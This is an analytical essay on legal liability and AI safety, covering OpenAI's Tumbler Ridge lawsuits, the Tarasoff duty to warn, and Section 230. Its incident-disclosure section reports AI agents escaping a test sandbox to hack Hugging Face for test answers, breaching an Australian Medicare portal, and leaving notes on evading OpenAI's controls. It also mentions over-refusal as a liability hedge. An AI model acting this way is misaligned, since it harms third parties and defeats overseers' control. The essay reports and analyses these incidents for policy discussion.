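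OpenAI later filed a motion that deals with the substance of the case. Its full text became public on 7 December 2026, some weeks after the filing, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The company argues that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, and says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

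These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts she sent. If she sent 2,000, ChatGPT refused about 90% of them. If she sent 50,000, it refused fewer than one in 25, and what it said in the rest matters more. As with the crisis referrals in *Raine*, each refusal is also a sign that the software had detected something wrong. It also matters how many of the 1,800 refusals came from the second account. A thousand refusals on an account that the company says it did not know was hers would show that ChatGPT was declining dangerous requests, but would also make people ask why no employee had looked at the account.

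The plaintiffs say that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for the shooter to get. OpenAI replies that after a run of safe answers, she complained about the new version and said she would use another AI model. It says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If so, the safeguard greatly reduced ChatGPT's part in whatever followed. But if another company's chatbot gave her what she wanted, the danger to the school may have fallen much less. OpenAI would also have had less chance to notice her plans, because she was using ChatGPT less.

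The conversations should settle some of this. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep them all sealed. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law restricting disclosure of electronic messages. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. She allowed narrow redactions, mainly of practical guidance on making weapons, and ordered the plaintiffs to file the rest publicly on 8 December. The complete logs attached to the province's complaint remained sealed while the parties discussed what else to withhold.

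Corley described ChatGPT's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" as a central issue in the cases. That wording puts more emphasis on what the product did than on the call. She had not ruled on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty, and the motion to dismiss was still pending on 8 December.

### What therapists owe to strangers

The duty OpenAI denies comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They decided he needed to be confined and told the campus police so, orally and in writing. The police let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her.

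Her parents sued. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect anyone they can reasonably identify as being in serious danger from a patient. The duty applies even if the therapist failed to recognise the danger but should have. People ordinarily have no duty to protect strangers from each other. The court based this exception on the therapist's relationship with the patient, even though the person in danger may never have met the therapist.

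Lior explains that California put the duty into a statute in 1985 and amended it in 2013, so that therapists now have a duty to "protect" rather than to "warn and protect". They satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the threatened victim and the police. Poddar's doctors had notified the police but not the victim. Nationally, 29 states require therapists to warn or protect, 17 allow them to, and the other four recognise no such duty.

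Under the California statute, a therapist who warns both the intended victim and the police has met the duty, even if the police do nothing and the patient kills someone. Lawyers call such a rule a *safe harbour* because it limits liability for those who meet stated conditions. If therapists had to guarantee the victim's safety, some might choose not to treat dangerous patients.

*Tarasoff* also casts some doubt on the province's claim about one telephone call, because the campus police in that case received a direct warning about a named victim and released the man anyway. A call in June 2025 could have protected people, but only if the RCMP had acted on it. To win damages, the plaintiffs will have to show that the call would probably have led the RCMP to take a step, such as removing weapons or arranging treatment, that was still protecting people the following February.

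OpenAI can reasonably argue that it is not like a therapist. A therapist has professional training, knows the patient and usually sees them more than once, while a chat reviewer sees only typed messages from someone who may be writing fiction. Even therapists find it hard to predict violence, and their duty depends on professional standards that have no settled equivalent for chat reviewers. The difference would be smaller if the plaintiffs could prove that trained threat assessors read the messages and recommended a call.

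OpenAI's point about identifiable victims is less convincing. A therapist who does not know whom a patient wants to hurt cannot warn the victim, but the police can visit the person who made the threat even if no target is known, and OpenAI's own policy is to report some threats to the police. Requiring an identifiable victim does help to keep the duty small, because people write violent things about nobody in particular all the time. Since *Tarasoff*, some courts have asked only whether the harm was foreseeable, while others have required a closer link to a particular victim.

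### The case for a narrow duty

Lior thinks courts should consider extending a limited version of the therapist's duty to AI companies. In her view the moral reason behind *Tarasoff* also applies to them, since a company can have special knowledge about a danger from someone it has a relationship with. A chatbot company also breaks less trust by warning someone than a therapist does, because it has made a weaker promise of confidentiality. She accepts that weak online privacy is usually a failure of the law, but argues that here it may help public safety.

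This is probably the most doubtful step in her argument. Some people tell a chatbot things they would not tell a therapist, perhaps because they think nobody is listening. As Lior also points out, a therapist sees a limited number of patients, whereas an AI company holds the private conversations of millions of people, and a broad duty to report them could turn the company into a surveillance service for governments.

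Lior's answer is a narrow duty that would cover only conversations that automated systems have already flagged as dangerous. Companies could keep other conversations inaccessible. Courts would ask an ordinary negligence question, whether the company responded reasonably to what it had found, and could avoid some of the argument about whether a chatbot is a defective product. Lior calls Tumbler Ridge a relatively straightforward case because classifiers had flagged the messages and people had read them.

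A broader duty would strengthen companies' incentive not to monitor their users. Lior answers that courts would reject "willful blindness", but this answer is weaker against a company that keeps its classifiers and stops asking people to read what they flag. Such a company could ban every flagged account automatically, which would look strict, and claim that no employee knew enough to call the police. A court could respond that *Tarasoff* also covers dangers a therapist should have recognised, and ask what a competent reviewer would have seen. But it would first have to decide how many flags a careful company should have people read, and nobody has set such a standard.

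### False alarms among 900 million users

Lior expects a duty to report threats to produce many false positives, but does not estimate how many. The share of flags that are false depends mostly on how rare real attackers are. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or 900 people, is planning a serious attack. Suppose also that over a year a classifier flags 90% of them, or 810, and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, or about 900,000. These rates are invented, and the classifier is probably better than any real one.

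More than 99.9% of the flags are then wrong, so people need to read them before anyone calls the police. Suppose reviewers with a high threshold report 90% of the flagged attackers and 1% of the people flagged by mistake, while reviewers with a low threshold report 95% and 10%.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers reported | 729 | 770 |
| Other people reported | 9,000 | 90,000 |
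| Share of reports that are right | 7.5% | 0.8% |

With the high threshold, about one report in 13 concerns a real attacker, and most police forces would surely want to receive such reports. Using the low threshold would identify about 40 more attackers but add 81,000 false reports, or about 2,000 for each additional attacker. If each false report takes ten hours of police time, that is 20,000 hours per additional attacker, or roughly a year's work for a dozen officers. Some people would consider that worthwhile to stop a school shooting.

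But police time is limited. If police everywhere could properly investigate only 10,000 reports a year, they could handle all 9,729 from the high threshold and reach all 729 reported attackers. If they picked 10,000 at random from the low-threshold reports, they would reach about 85. They would do better in practice, because they can check which people own guns or have threatened someone before. OpenAI cannot look those things up, which is a strong argument for sending police uncertain cases. Still, police who find nothing in 99 reports out of 100 are likely to read the next one less carefully.

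Reporting can also harm the people reported. Many of them would be novelists, angry teenagers or people frightened by their own thoughts, and armed officers would visit some of them. Robert McDaniel believes he was shot because Chicago police had visited him. Perhaps more often, people with violent thoughts would stop mentioning them to a chatbot that might have persuaded them to get help.

This changes how the province's phrase about one telephone call should be read. Any single call is a small burden compared with eight deaths, so each call looks worth making, even for the weakest flag. But a company that follows this reasoning for one account must follow it for every similar account, and after an attack the public sees only the call that might have worked. The calculation still does not excuse OpenAI over Van Rootselaar, because the classifier had already flagged her account and several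 of those who read her messages thought she was dangerous. The base rate for all users is a poor guide to the risk from someone whom reviewers have already picked out. It would be more useful to know how many other accounts caused the same level of concern among the staff in 2025, and how many of those users went on to hurt someone.

A safe harbour like the one for therapists could make over-reporting worse. If calling the police ends a company's liability, and a false report has no consequences for the company, its lawyers will advise it to report every doubtful case. Therapists have less reason to do this, because they have few patients to report and a needless report may lose them a patient's trust. An AI company could use software to send 90,000 reports. A duty for AI companies would probably have to penalise careless reports as well as negligent failures to report.

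### A flag reversed and a threat not detected

Two other cases against OpenAI help show what difference the flag makes. *Doe v. OpenAI* concerns an account that OpenAI had flagged for mass-casualty weapons and then restored. In some ways this looks worse than the Tumbler Ridge decision, because OpenAI restored the user's access after a warning, whereas Van Rootselaar had to open a new account without the company's permission.

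But a company can restore an account without being careless. On the figures above, a company that banned every flagged user would ban about 1,100 innocent people for each attacker, and it ought to let most of them back in. Whether the decision was careless depends on what the reviewer read before restoring the account and whether anything in it should have caused more concern. The record of that decision may look terrible later, like a low VioGén rating in a murdered woman's file. If courts treated the reversal alone as proof of carelessness, companies would stop correcting their mistakes, and wrongly banned users would stay banned.

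A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack and helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, a defence the widow rejects, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Florida's attorney general is conducting a separate criminal investigation of the company.

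OpenAI cannot say that it knew nothing about Van Rootselaar, because its own classifier and staff had flagged the threats. A company that detects a threat and stays silent is therefore probably worse off in court than one that never detects it. Among the chatbot cases, this is about the clearest example of a safety measure adding to legal exposure. But it shows only part of the incentive, because the widow in the Florida case is suing anyway, and her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman does not depend on a flag. A company that gave up detection would keep its best defence to a failure-to-warn claim, but it would face more claims like hers, including some over attacks that a ban or a police visit would have stopped.

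A flag that leads to a call to the police may prevent much of the harm, unlike a flag that nobody acts on. Under a rule like California's, the call would also reduce the company's blame. The danger for OpenAI was in flagging threats without calling the police.

### How OpenAI changed its rules

OpenAI has since changed its threshold for referring accounts to the police. In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, on 26 February 2026, it said it would refer the same account under its current rules (BetaKit, *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) adds that the company would get better at detecting people who return after breaking its rules on violence, which addresses the weakness the second account had exposed.

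By April, OpenAI was describing its procedure in more detail. *Our commitment to community safety* explains that staff investigate a small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply. They rate the risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others. This threshold sounds much like the old one, so the real change must lie in how staff interpret it. Outsiders cannot judge the size of the change unless OpenAI publishes how many people it reports and how many of the reports lead to anything.

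In the copy of the letter kept by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI says that it had brought in outside experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", which was probably after the June ban but before the shooting. If the refined criteria already covered Van Rootselaar's messages, somebody who reread the old bans that autumn might have called the RCMP in time. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Altman has now agreed to review previously flagged cases. Spain's police had the same problem when they improved VioGén but left officers using an older version. It is sensible to expect a company that lowers its threshold to reread old flags, but if every improvement also creates a backlog of old decisions to answer for, some companies will improve more slowly.

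American evidence law removes part of that worry. Federal courts generally do not let a claimant use a defendant's later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence. It is less clear whether the rule also covers OpenAI's statement that it would now have called the police.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the deeper problem is letting AI companies regulate themselves when they could be required to report violent threats. A legal requirement would take the choice of threshold for reporting away from people with a financial interest in it. Legislators would then have to set the threshold, and they would be accountable both for attackers who fell below it and for police visits to innocent people.

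## How liability changes what AI developers do about safety

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised to report more threats to the police, even though detecting fewer threats would have been a cheaper way to protect itself from failure-to-warn claims. One promise doesn't show that liability is harmless, but it is a reason to look for evidence before assuming that lawsuits make AI companies drop safety measures.

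### What developers have done so far

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest argument that liability could discourage safety testing. Testing a product can give a future claimant evidence that it causes harm and that its maker knew, and proof of knowledge makes punitive damages possible. A company therefore has a reason not to test or, if a test goes badly, not to investigate further or tell anyone. Market pressure already creates much of this incentive, and lawsuits add to it. Ramakrishnan expects the problem to be worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, because regulators can require the makers of those products to report hazards.

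This prediction rests mainly on experience in other industries, such as litigation over toxic substances, and Ramakrishnan does not describe an AI company that cancelled a test on legal advice. The best-known allegation about skipped testing concerns competition instead. The Raine family says that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before Google's Gemini. If so, the lawsuit penalises the company for cutting its testing.

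After OpenAI's agents hacked another company, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar incidents. One of them said it refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). Fear of liability could explain the refusal, but so could concern about its reputation or trade secrets. But OpenAI also added safety measures while it was being sued. It introduced parental controls the month after the Raines sued, and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, when it faced dozens of lawsuits. It may have planned both regardless of the lawsuits.

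There is little evidence that fear of liability has made AI developers weaken their safety measures. But such weakening would be hard to detect, because a developer that skips a test has no results to publish, and companies can usually keep their lawyers' advice confidential.

### What each measure adds and removes

| Measure | Exposure it adds | Exposure it removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | Signs that the software detected a danger; claims over withheld help | Claims that the chatbot gave harmful instructions |
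| Classifiers | Flags that make later harm look foreseeable | Claims over the messages they block |
| Human review of flags | Proof that an employee knew | Claims that the company ignored its own warnings |
| Reports to police | Complaints from people reported by mistake | Claims that the company failed to warn anyone |
| Published safety frameworks | Claims that the company broke or exaggerated its promises | Penalties for not publishing; some doubt about whether it took care |
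| Incident disclosure | Admissions that claimants and officials can quote | Penalties and anger over concealment |
| Cooperation between companies | Antitrust claims | Some uncertainty about what counts as reasonable care |

The first four measures depend on each other. A company that pays for a classifier but not for reviewers has evidence of danger but can't defend itself by showing that it acted on it, unless the classifier also blocks something. A company that pays for reviewers but never calls the police is in the position OpenAI was in over Tumbler Ridge. For threats to other people, a company may be legally safest if it does everything or nothing, which is a problem for a start-up that can afford only the first step.

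A refusal is different because it can prevent harm on its own, as well as give the company an argument to make in court.

### Published promises

On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly allege that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. This kind of claim concerns what the company said, so a state usually does not have to prove that carelessness caused a particular death.

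The states use OpenAI's own statements against it. They cite its non-profit status, the age ratings it claimed for its app, and a pledge, which they say it broke, to devote more of its computing power to safety research. In an earlier complaint, the Florida Attorney General (2026) opens by responding "Not so" to OpenAI's web page on parental controls.

A company without parental controls could not have made the statement that Florida is challenging, but it would still have faced the other allegations. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) says the eight states accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) adds that some of the states want to restrict self-improving models unless someone can show that the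 models are aligned with human values, a demand that no parental control would meet.

OpenAI could reduce its risk of liability by describing its safeguards more modestly. In its reply to the lawsuits, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it said that "no system can be perfect". If OpenAI told parents on a web page roughly how often its alerts miss a teenager in distress, the page would be hard to call deceptive, though it would also make the safeguards less appealing to parents.

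The allegations may all concern events before ChatGPT for Teens came out in August, but the states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections do not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it has a safe product for teenagers. Parents choose the teenage version for its protections, so they have a stronger complaint if a protection does not work as described than if the protections do not stop every harm. OpenAI might fairly answer the second complaint by objecting to a comparison with a perfect product.

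Some companies can no longer avoid the risk of liability by publishing nothing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for making a materially false or misleading statement about those risks or for failing to follow its own framework. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

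Penalizing companies for breaking their own safety frameworks could discourage specific promises. Suppose one company promises ten tests before each release and runs nine, while another promises "appropriate testing" and runs three. The first company has broken its framework despite taking more care than the second, which may not have broken its own. The fine is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but a finding that it had misled the public about catastrophic risk would probably do it more harm.

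### Disclosing incidents

The incident the members of Congress asked about happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. An agent escaped from a test environment that was meant to have no internet access. It then attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, for several days to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI did not realise what had happened until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI, according to a letter that 15 attorneys general sent OpenAI on 3 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026).

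The letter quotes OpenAI's public account of the incident several times and uses the company's description of its tests to specify which ones OpenAI should stop. It also tells OpenAI to preserve any complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards. If an engineer asked in writing for closer monitoring, 15 attorneys general may therefore want to read that request.

The tests show what a model can do before customers get it, and stopping them would mean losing that information. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop only until it could show that it could run them safely. That is reasonable, because the badly contained test had itself caused new harm to another company, rather than just failing to prevent all of the harm it was meant to reduce.

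The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a further inquiry on 21 August. Within days OpenAI published a technical report on the hack. According to Fortune (2026), the report found that the agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time and computing power to attempt a task that might be impossible. OpenAI said it hoped the report would help other companies, and this finding could help any that run similar tests. In October the eight states cited OpenAI's admissions about the hack, and Iowa added a separate claim about how the company tests its agents.

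Those admissions gave the states material, but OpenAI kept publishing them after the August letter. By 16 October it had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. CNN (2026) reports that Meta and Anthropic also disclosed unsanctioned actions by their systems during cybersecurity tests.

Delaying disclosure can add to the blame a developer receives, as the reaction in Australia shows. In June an OpenAI agent hacked the government's Medicare statistics portal and, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI took nearly three months to disclose it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" (*'Expressed my disappointment'*, Fortune, 2026). But much of the anger was about the delay, which left officials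 furious, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). It is not publicly known whether OpenAI waited because of legal advice, a slow investigation or something else.

Suppose an incident costs a company three times as much if it comes out later than if the company admits it at once. A purely self-interested company should then disclose whenever the chance of discovery is above one in three. That chance is often high when an agent breaks into someone else's computers, because the victim may notice, but it is much lower when an agent misbehaves inside the company's own systems. The August letter mentions one such internal case, in which an agent left notes apparently telling future versions of itself how to escape OpenAI's controls. Fear of liability is most likely to suppress reports of incidents like this, which may also be the most useful early warnings.

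Companies publish some of their internal incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by METR, which evaluates AI models, includes 21 from Anthropic's recent system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more anonymously. Ranking companies by this list would make Anthropic look seven times as bad as OpenAI, when it may just have published more. A company that expects to be judged this way has a reason to publish less.

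Clearer rules on reporting incidents would help. In September a news report exposed another case, in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying that it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared, that its disclosure practices "need to expand", and that the field had no clear standard for what to report. The excuse is convenient but partly valid. Fortune reported at the time that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. SB 53 requires reports only of a narrow class of "critical safety incidents". The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, so they cannot treat silence as the cautious choice.

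### Agreeing to be careful

Developers that cooperate on safety risk a different kind of lawsuit, from customers who want the product sooner. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers accused the companies of an illegal agreement among competitors, and based the accusation on company leaders' public support for slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

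The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of one. Their lawsuit is still a warning to companies that do want to coordinate. If four companies agreed to delay their next models by six months for safety testing, antitrust law might well treat the delay itself as the injury, however many accidents it prevented. The model of attribution shares does not cover this case, because the companies would be paying damages for the mitigation rather than for the residual harm.

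Amodei's request is probably the clearest documented case of a developer citing legal risk as an obstacle to a safety measure, but it does not show that Anthropic gave anything up. Companies can also do much useful cooperation without agreeing on when to release products. They can publish test methods, or report incidents to an outside group that removes the companies' names, as METR did with the two anonymous incidents.

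### How a company might respond

A company that fears being blamed for an imperfect safeguard could stop looking for problems. A large developer would find this hard to justify when its competitors run tests and publish the results.

A developer could keep looking for safety problems but write less down. Staff might discuss a worrying result by telephone, which would be very hard for outsiders to detect. Deleting existing records is riskier, and the August letter warned OpenAI that a court could punish it for failing to preserve evidence. Ramakrishnan describes a more drastic way to avoid records, which is to publish the model for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can log who uses it for what. It has no such logs for downloaded copies, and the victims of a cyberattack may never prove which model the attacker used. A company could therefore reduce its exposure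 to liability by choosing the more dangerous kind of release. A negligence claim would partly offset that advantage, since a jury could find the release itself careless.

Making models refuse too often is a cheaper way for developers to limit liability. This could explain why chatbots withheld medical information in IatroBench, although the study did not show that fear of liability was the cause. Developers could also err in the opposite direction by reporting users to the police too often, but no evidence shows that AI companies do this yet.

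The remaining option is to improve the safeguard. OpenAI says it has done this for conversations about suicide and for threats of violence, both times after deaths and bad publicity. Lawsuits may have contributed, but OpenAI announced its lower threshold for calling the police before anyone had sued over Tumbler Ridge. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of research that found reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the payments do. If that holds for AI, a company may improve a safeguard mainly to avoid more bad publicity, regardless of how the courts would have ruled.

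### The case that liability rewards care

Several legal writers, including van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think that a precaution reduces both the chance of an injury and the chance that a court will blame the developer if one happens. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. So a company that drops a standard safeguard to avoid creating evidence gives claimants evidence that it was negligent.

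In a primer for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) list precautions such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, monitoring how customers use them and protecting model files from theft. They accept that taking precautions can also count against a developer, because it helps to show that misuse was foreseeable. But leading companies' precautions can show this for the whole industry, so a company that took none would still have trouble claiming that nobody could have expected the misuse.

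A company can be liable for neglecting a precaution even if most of its industry neglects it too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) says that following industry standards is persuasive evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it.

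Kierans and colleagues also argue that thorough documentation lowers liability. They rely on a study of nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of how a company manages risk can greatly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. They contrast this with Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where nuclear governance encouraged what other researchers called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

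The comparison is helpful but limited. A jury may not respond to an alarming email in line with what judges and insurers say they value. AI developers also lack the legal cap on accident liability that American nuclear operators have. Records help a company only if they show that it responded sensibly to what it found. Even then, Ramakrishnan warns, the same records can help claimants prove causation and show that the company knew about the risk.

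The defences that companies have raised support the optimistic view. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer facing a claim over a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers all said that they had taken reasonable precautions. In its answer in *Raine*, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing before its release, an argument it could not have made without the tests.

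Fathom, an AI governance organisation, says the court in *Garcia* let the negligence claim proceed on the allegation that Character.AI's developers knew about the risks. It also points out that non-experts will judge a developer's choices only after someone has been harmed, perhaps many years later. By then, a test now considered thorough may seem crude.

### Which pressure is stronger

Liability can discourage a developer from testing for flaws if knowing about a flaw raises what it must pay for each remaining injury. In an invented example, a model has a flaw that will lead to $100 million in claims if nobody looks for it. A test would find the flaw, and a $30 million fix would prevent 60% of the harm. But the records would then prove that the company knew about the flaw, so it expects to pay twice as much for each remaining injury. Testing and fixing would cost the company 30 + 2 × 40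 = $110 million, which is $10 million more than not looking.

Suppose that every competitor runs this test. A jury would then probably call a company careless for skipping it. If that raises the cost of skipping the test by half, to $150 million, the company saves $40 million by testing.

| | Cost of not looking | Company tests if the fix removes more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody else runs the test | $100 million | 65% of the harm |
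| Every competitor runs it | $150 million | 40% of the harm |

The second row is probably more accurate for safeguards that most large developers already use. Refusing dangerous requests and testing models before release are now so common that a company would be foolish to drop them for legal reasons. The first row better describes new measures, such as a test for a danger nobody has studied. Choi says the law would not expect a reasonable developer to adopt cutting-edge research not yet well established in practice. The first company to try a new test therefore gets little protection from common practice, and it creates the first records of the danger. If the test works and the company publishes it, other companies may have to adopt it, which is good for the public but gives the first company no legal reward.

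The two pressures may affect different people within a company. Ramakrishnan notes that under negligence law, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that following best practice offers some protection against ruinous claims. The same lawyer might advise engineers to be careful about what they put in writing. Outsiders can see the tests that result from the first piece of advice, but they would learn of the second only if a lawsuit uncovered it.

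## Laws already written to protect imperfect help

Legislators have several times passed a law to protect a useful but imperfect measure because they decided that liability was discouraging it. One of these laws resulted from two American lawsuits against online services in the 1990s. The first judge cleared a service that did not check what it carried, but four years later another judge held a service responsible because it did check.

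### CompuServe and Prodigy

CompuServe ran an online library with more than 150 forums. One of them carried *Rumorville*, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism, which an outside firm uploaded straight to subscribers. In April 1990 *Rumorville* allegedly called a rival newsletter a "new start-up scam", and the rival's owners sued CompuServe for libel.

The judge in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) compared the company to a library, according to the edited opinion in *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, a set of readings for law students. A newspaper is liable for a libel it prints as if it had written it, but a library or bookshop is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. CompuServe won because it had received no complaints about *Rumorville*, the publication at issue. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that this rule gave online services an incentive not to know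 what they were hosting.

Prodigy, a competitor with at least two million subscribers, advertised itself as a family service. Its software screened every message for offensive language, and contractors called board leaders could delete messages that broke its guidelines. In October 1994 an unknown user of its Money Talk board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage on Long Island, of "major criminal fraud" over a share offering. The brokerage sued Prodigy for $200 million.

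In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Prodigy argued that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day. The judge, Ain, held that Prodigy was a publisher like a newspaper, even though its control over its boards was incomplete, because its "conscious choice" to control them had opened it up to greater liability. Ain answered the objection that other services would now stop moderating by saying that customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the added risk.

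That was optimistic, since this one lawsuit demanded roughly $100 per Prodigy subscriber. The ruling also held Prodigy responsible for a harm that its filter did little to prevent, because software that looks for swear words does not detect a false accusation of fraud. For libel, the filter therefore brought Prodigy liability and no benefit, like a flag that nobody acts on.

Prodigy never had to pay damages under the ruling. RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995) reports that Stratton Oakmont dropped the case that October in a settlement that included a statement of regret from Prodigy. Four years later the brokerage's founder and its president, whom the messages had also accused, pleaded guilty to securities fraud. Deleting every message that drew a legal threat would have removed a warning investors could have used.

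### Why Section 230 also protects services that do nothing

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), the law's main protection bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else wrote, and from holding it liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. Christopher Cox, one of the law's two sponsors, called the Prodigy ruling, *Stratton Oakmont*, "backward" and described services that screened messages as "computer Good Samaritans". The report accompanying the final bill named the ruling as one that Congress meant to overrule.

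Congress might have meant only to put Prodigy back in CompuServe's position, free to screen posts but liable for any libel it knew about. Kenneth Zeran's case tested that reading. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the attack, and told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisement, and he could not change his number because he ran a business from it. AOL promised to remove the message, but more appeared, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

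Zeran argued that AOL was like a bookshop that a customer has warned about a libellous book. In *Zeran v. America Online*, the appeal court's chief judge, Wilkinson (1997), rejected the argument. He reasoned partly from the word "publisher", which in libel law includes anyone who passes a libel on. He also thought that liability for known libels would defeat the purpose of the law. A service that looked for bad messages would find more of them, and each would give somebody "a stronger basis for liability", so services would stop looking. They would also delete anything that anyone complained about, true or false, because complaints are easy to make and only keeping the message would risk liability.

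The protection had to be this broad because, once Wilkinson had ruled out liability based on knowledge, the text offered no other way to separate a careful service from an idle one. Congress had required good faith from services that take messages down but had set no condition for services that leave them up. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in Encyc's *Moderator's dilemma*, says that a service that tries and fails gets the same legal answer as one that doesn't try at all.

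In the model, Section 230 sets both a0 and a1 close to zero, which removes the penalty for moderating but doesn't add a reward. A service will still take measures that are free or that please its users or advertisers, but it has little legal reason to pay for anything else. Franks (2024) told Congress that the law was meant to "enable and incentivize" services to protect their users from harmful content, but in the model it mainly enables them to do so.

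### What the protection achieved and what it cost

Section 230 probably helped bring about the heavy moderation that large online services now do, but there is no American internet without it to compare. The best available test came in 2018, when Congress withdrew part of the protection for claims about sex trafficking. Within days of the final vote, Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its entire American personals section, saying it could not take the risk. This is close to what Wilkinson had predicted, since the site removed lawful and unlawful advertisements together instead of trying to screen them better. But this was only one company's decision, and people who thought the personals did more harm than good would count the closure as a success.

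The law has left people with serious injuries and nobody to sue. Zeran lost against AOL and never sued the person who posted the advertisements, whom nobody had identified. The Congressional Research Service describes several later cases. A girl assaulted by an older teenager she had met through MySpace could not sue the site for lacking basic safety measures. A man whose former boyfriend used the dating app Grindr to harass him lost a similar claim. California's highest court would not even let a business enforce an order requiring the review site Yelp to remove statements about the business that another court had found defamatory.

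Cases like these are hard to defend as protection for imperfect help, because the plaintiffs complained that the companies had barely tried. The Department of Justice has proposed a "Bad Samaritan" exception that would deny Section 230 protection to "truly bad actors". A company that sincerely tried to filter harmful material but missed some would keep its protection. But a plaintiff's lawyer could accuse almost any service of being a bad actor, and the service might have to disclose its internal records to show that it wasn't.

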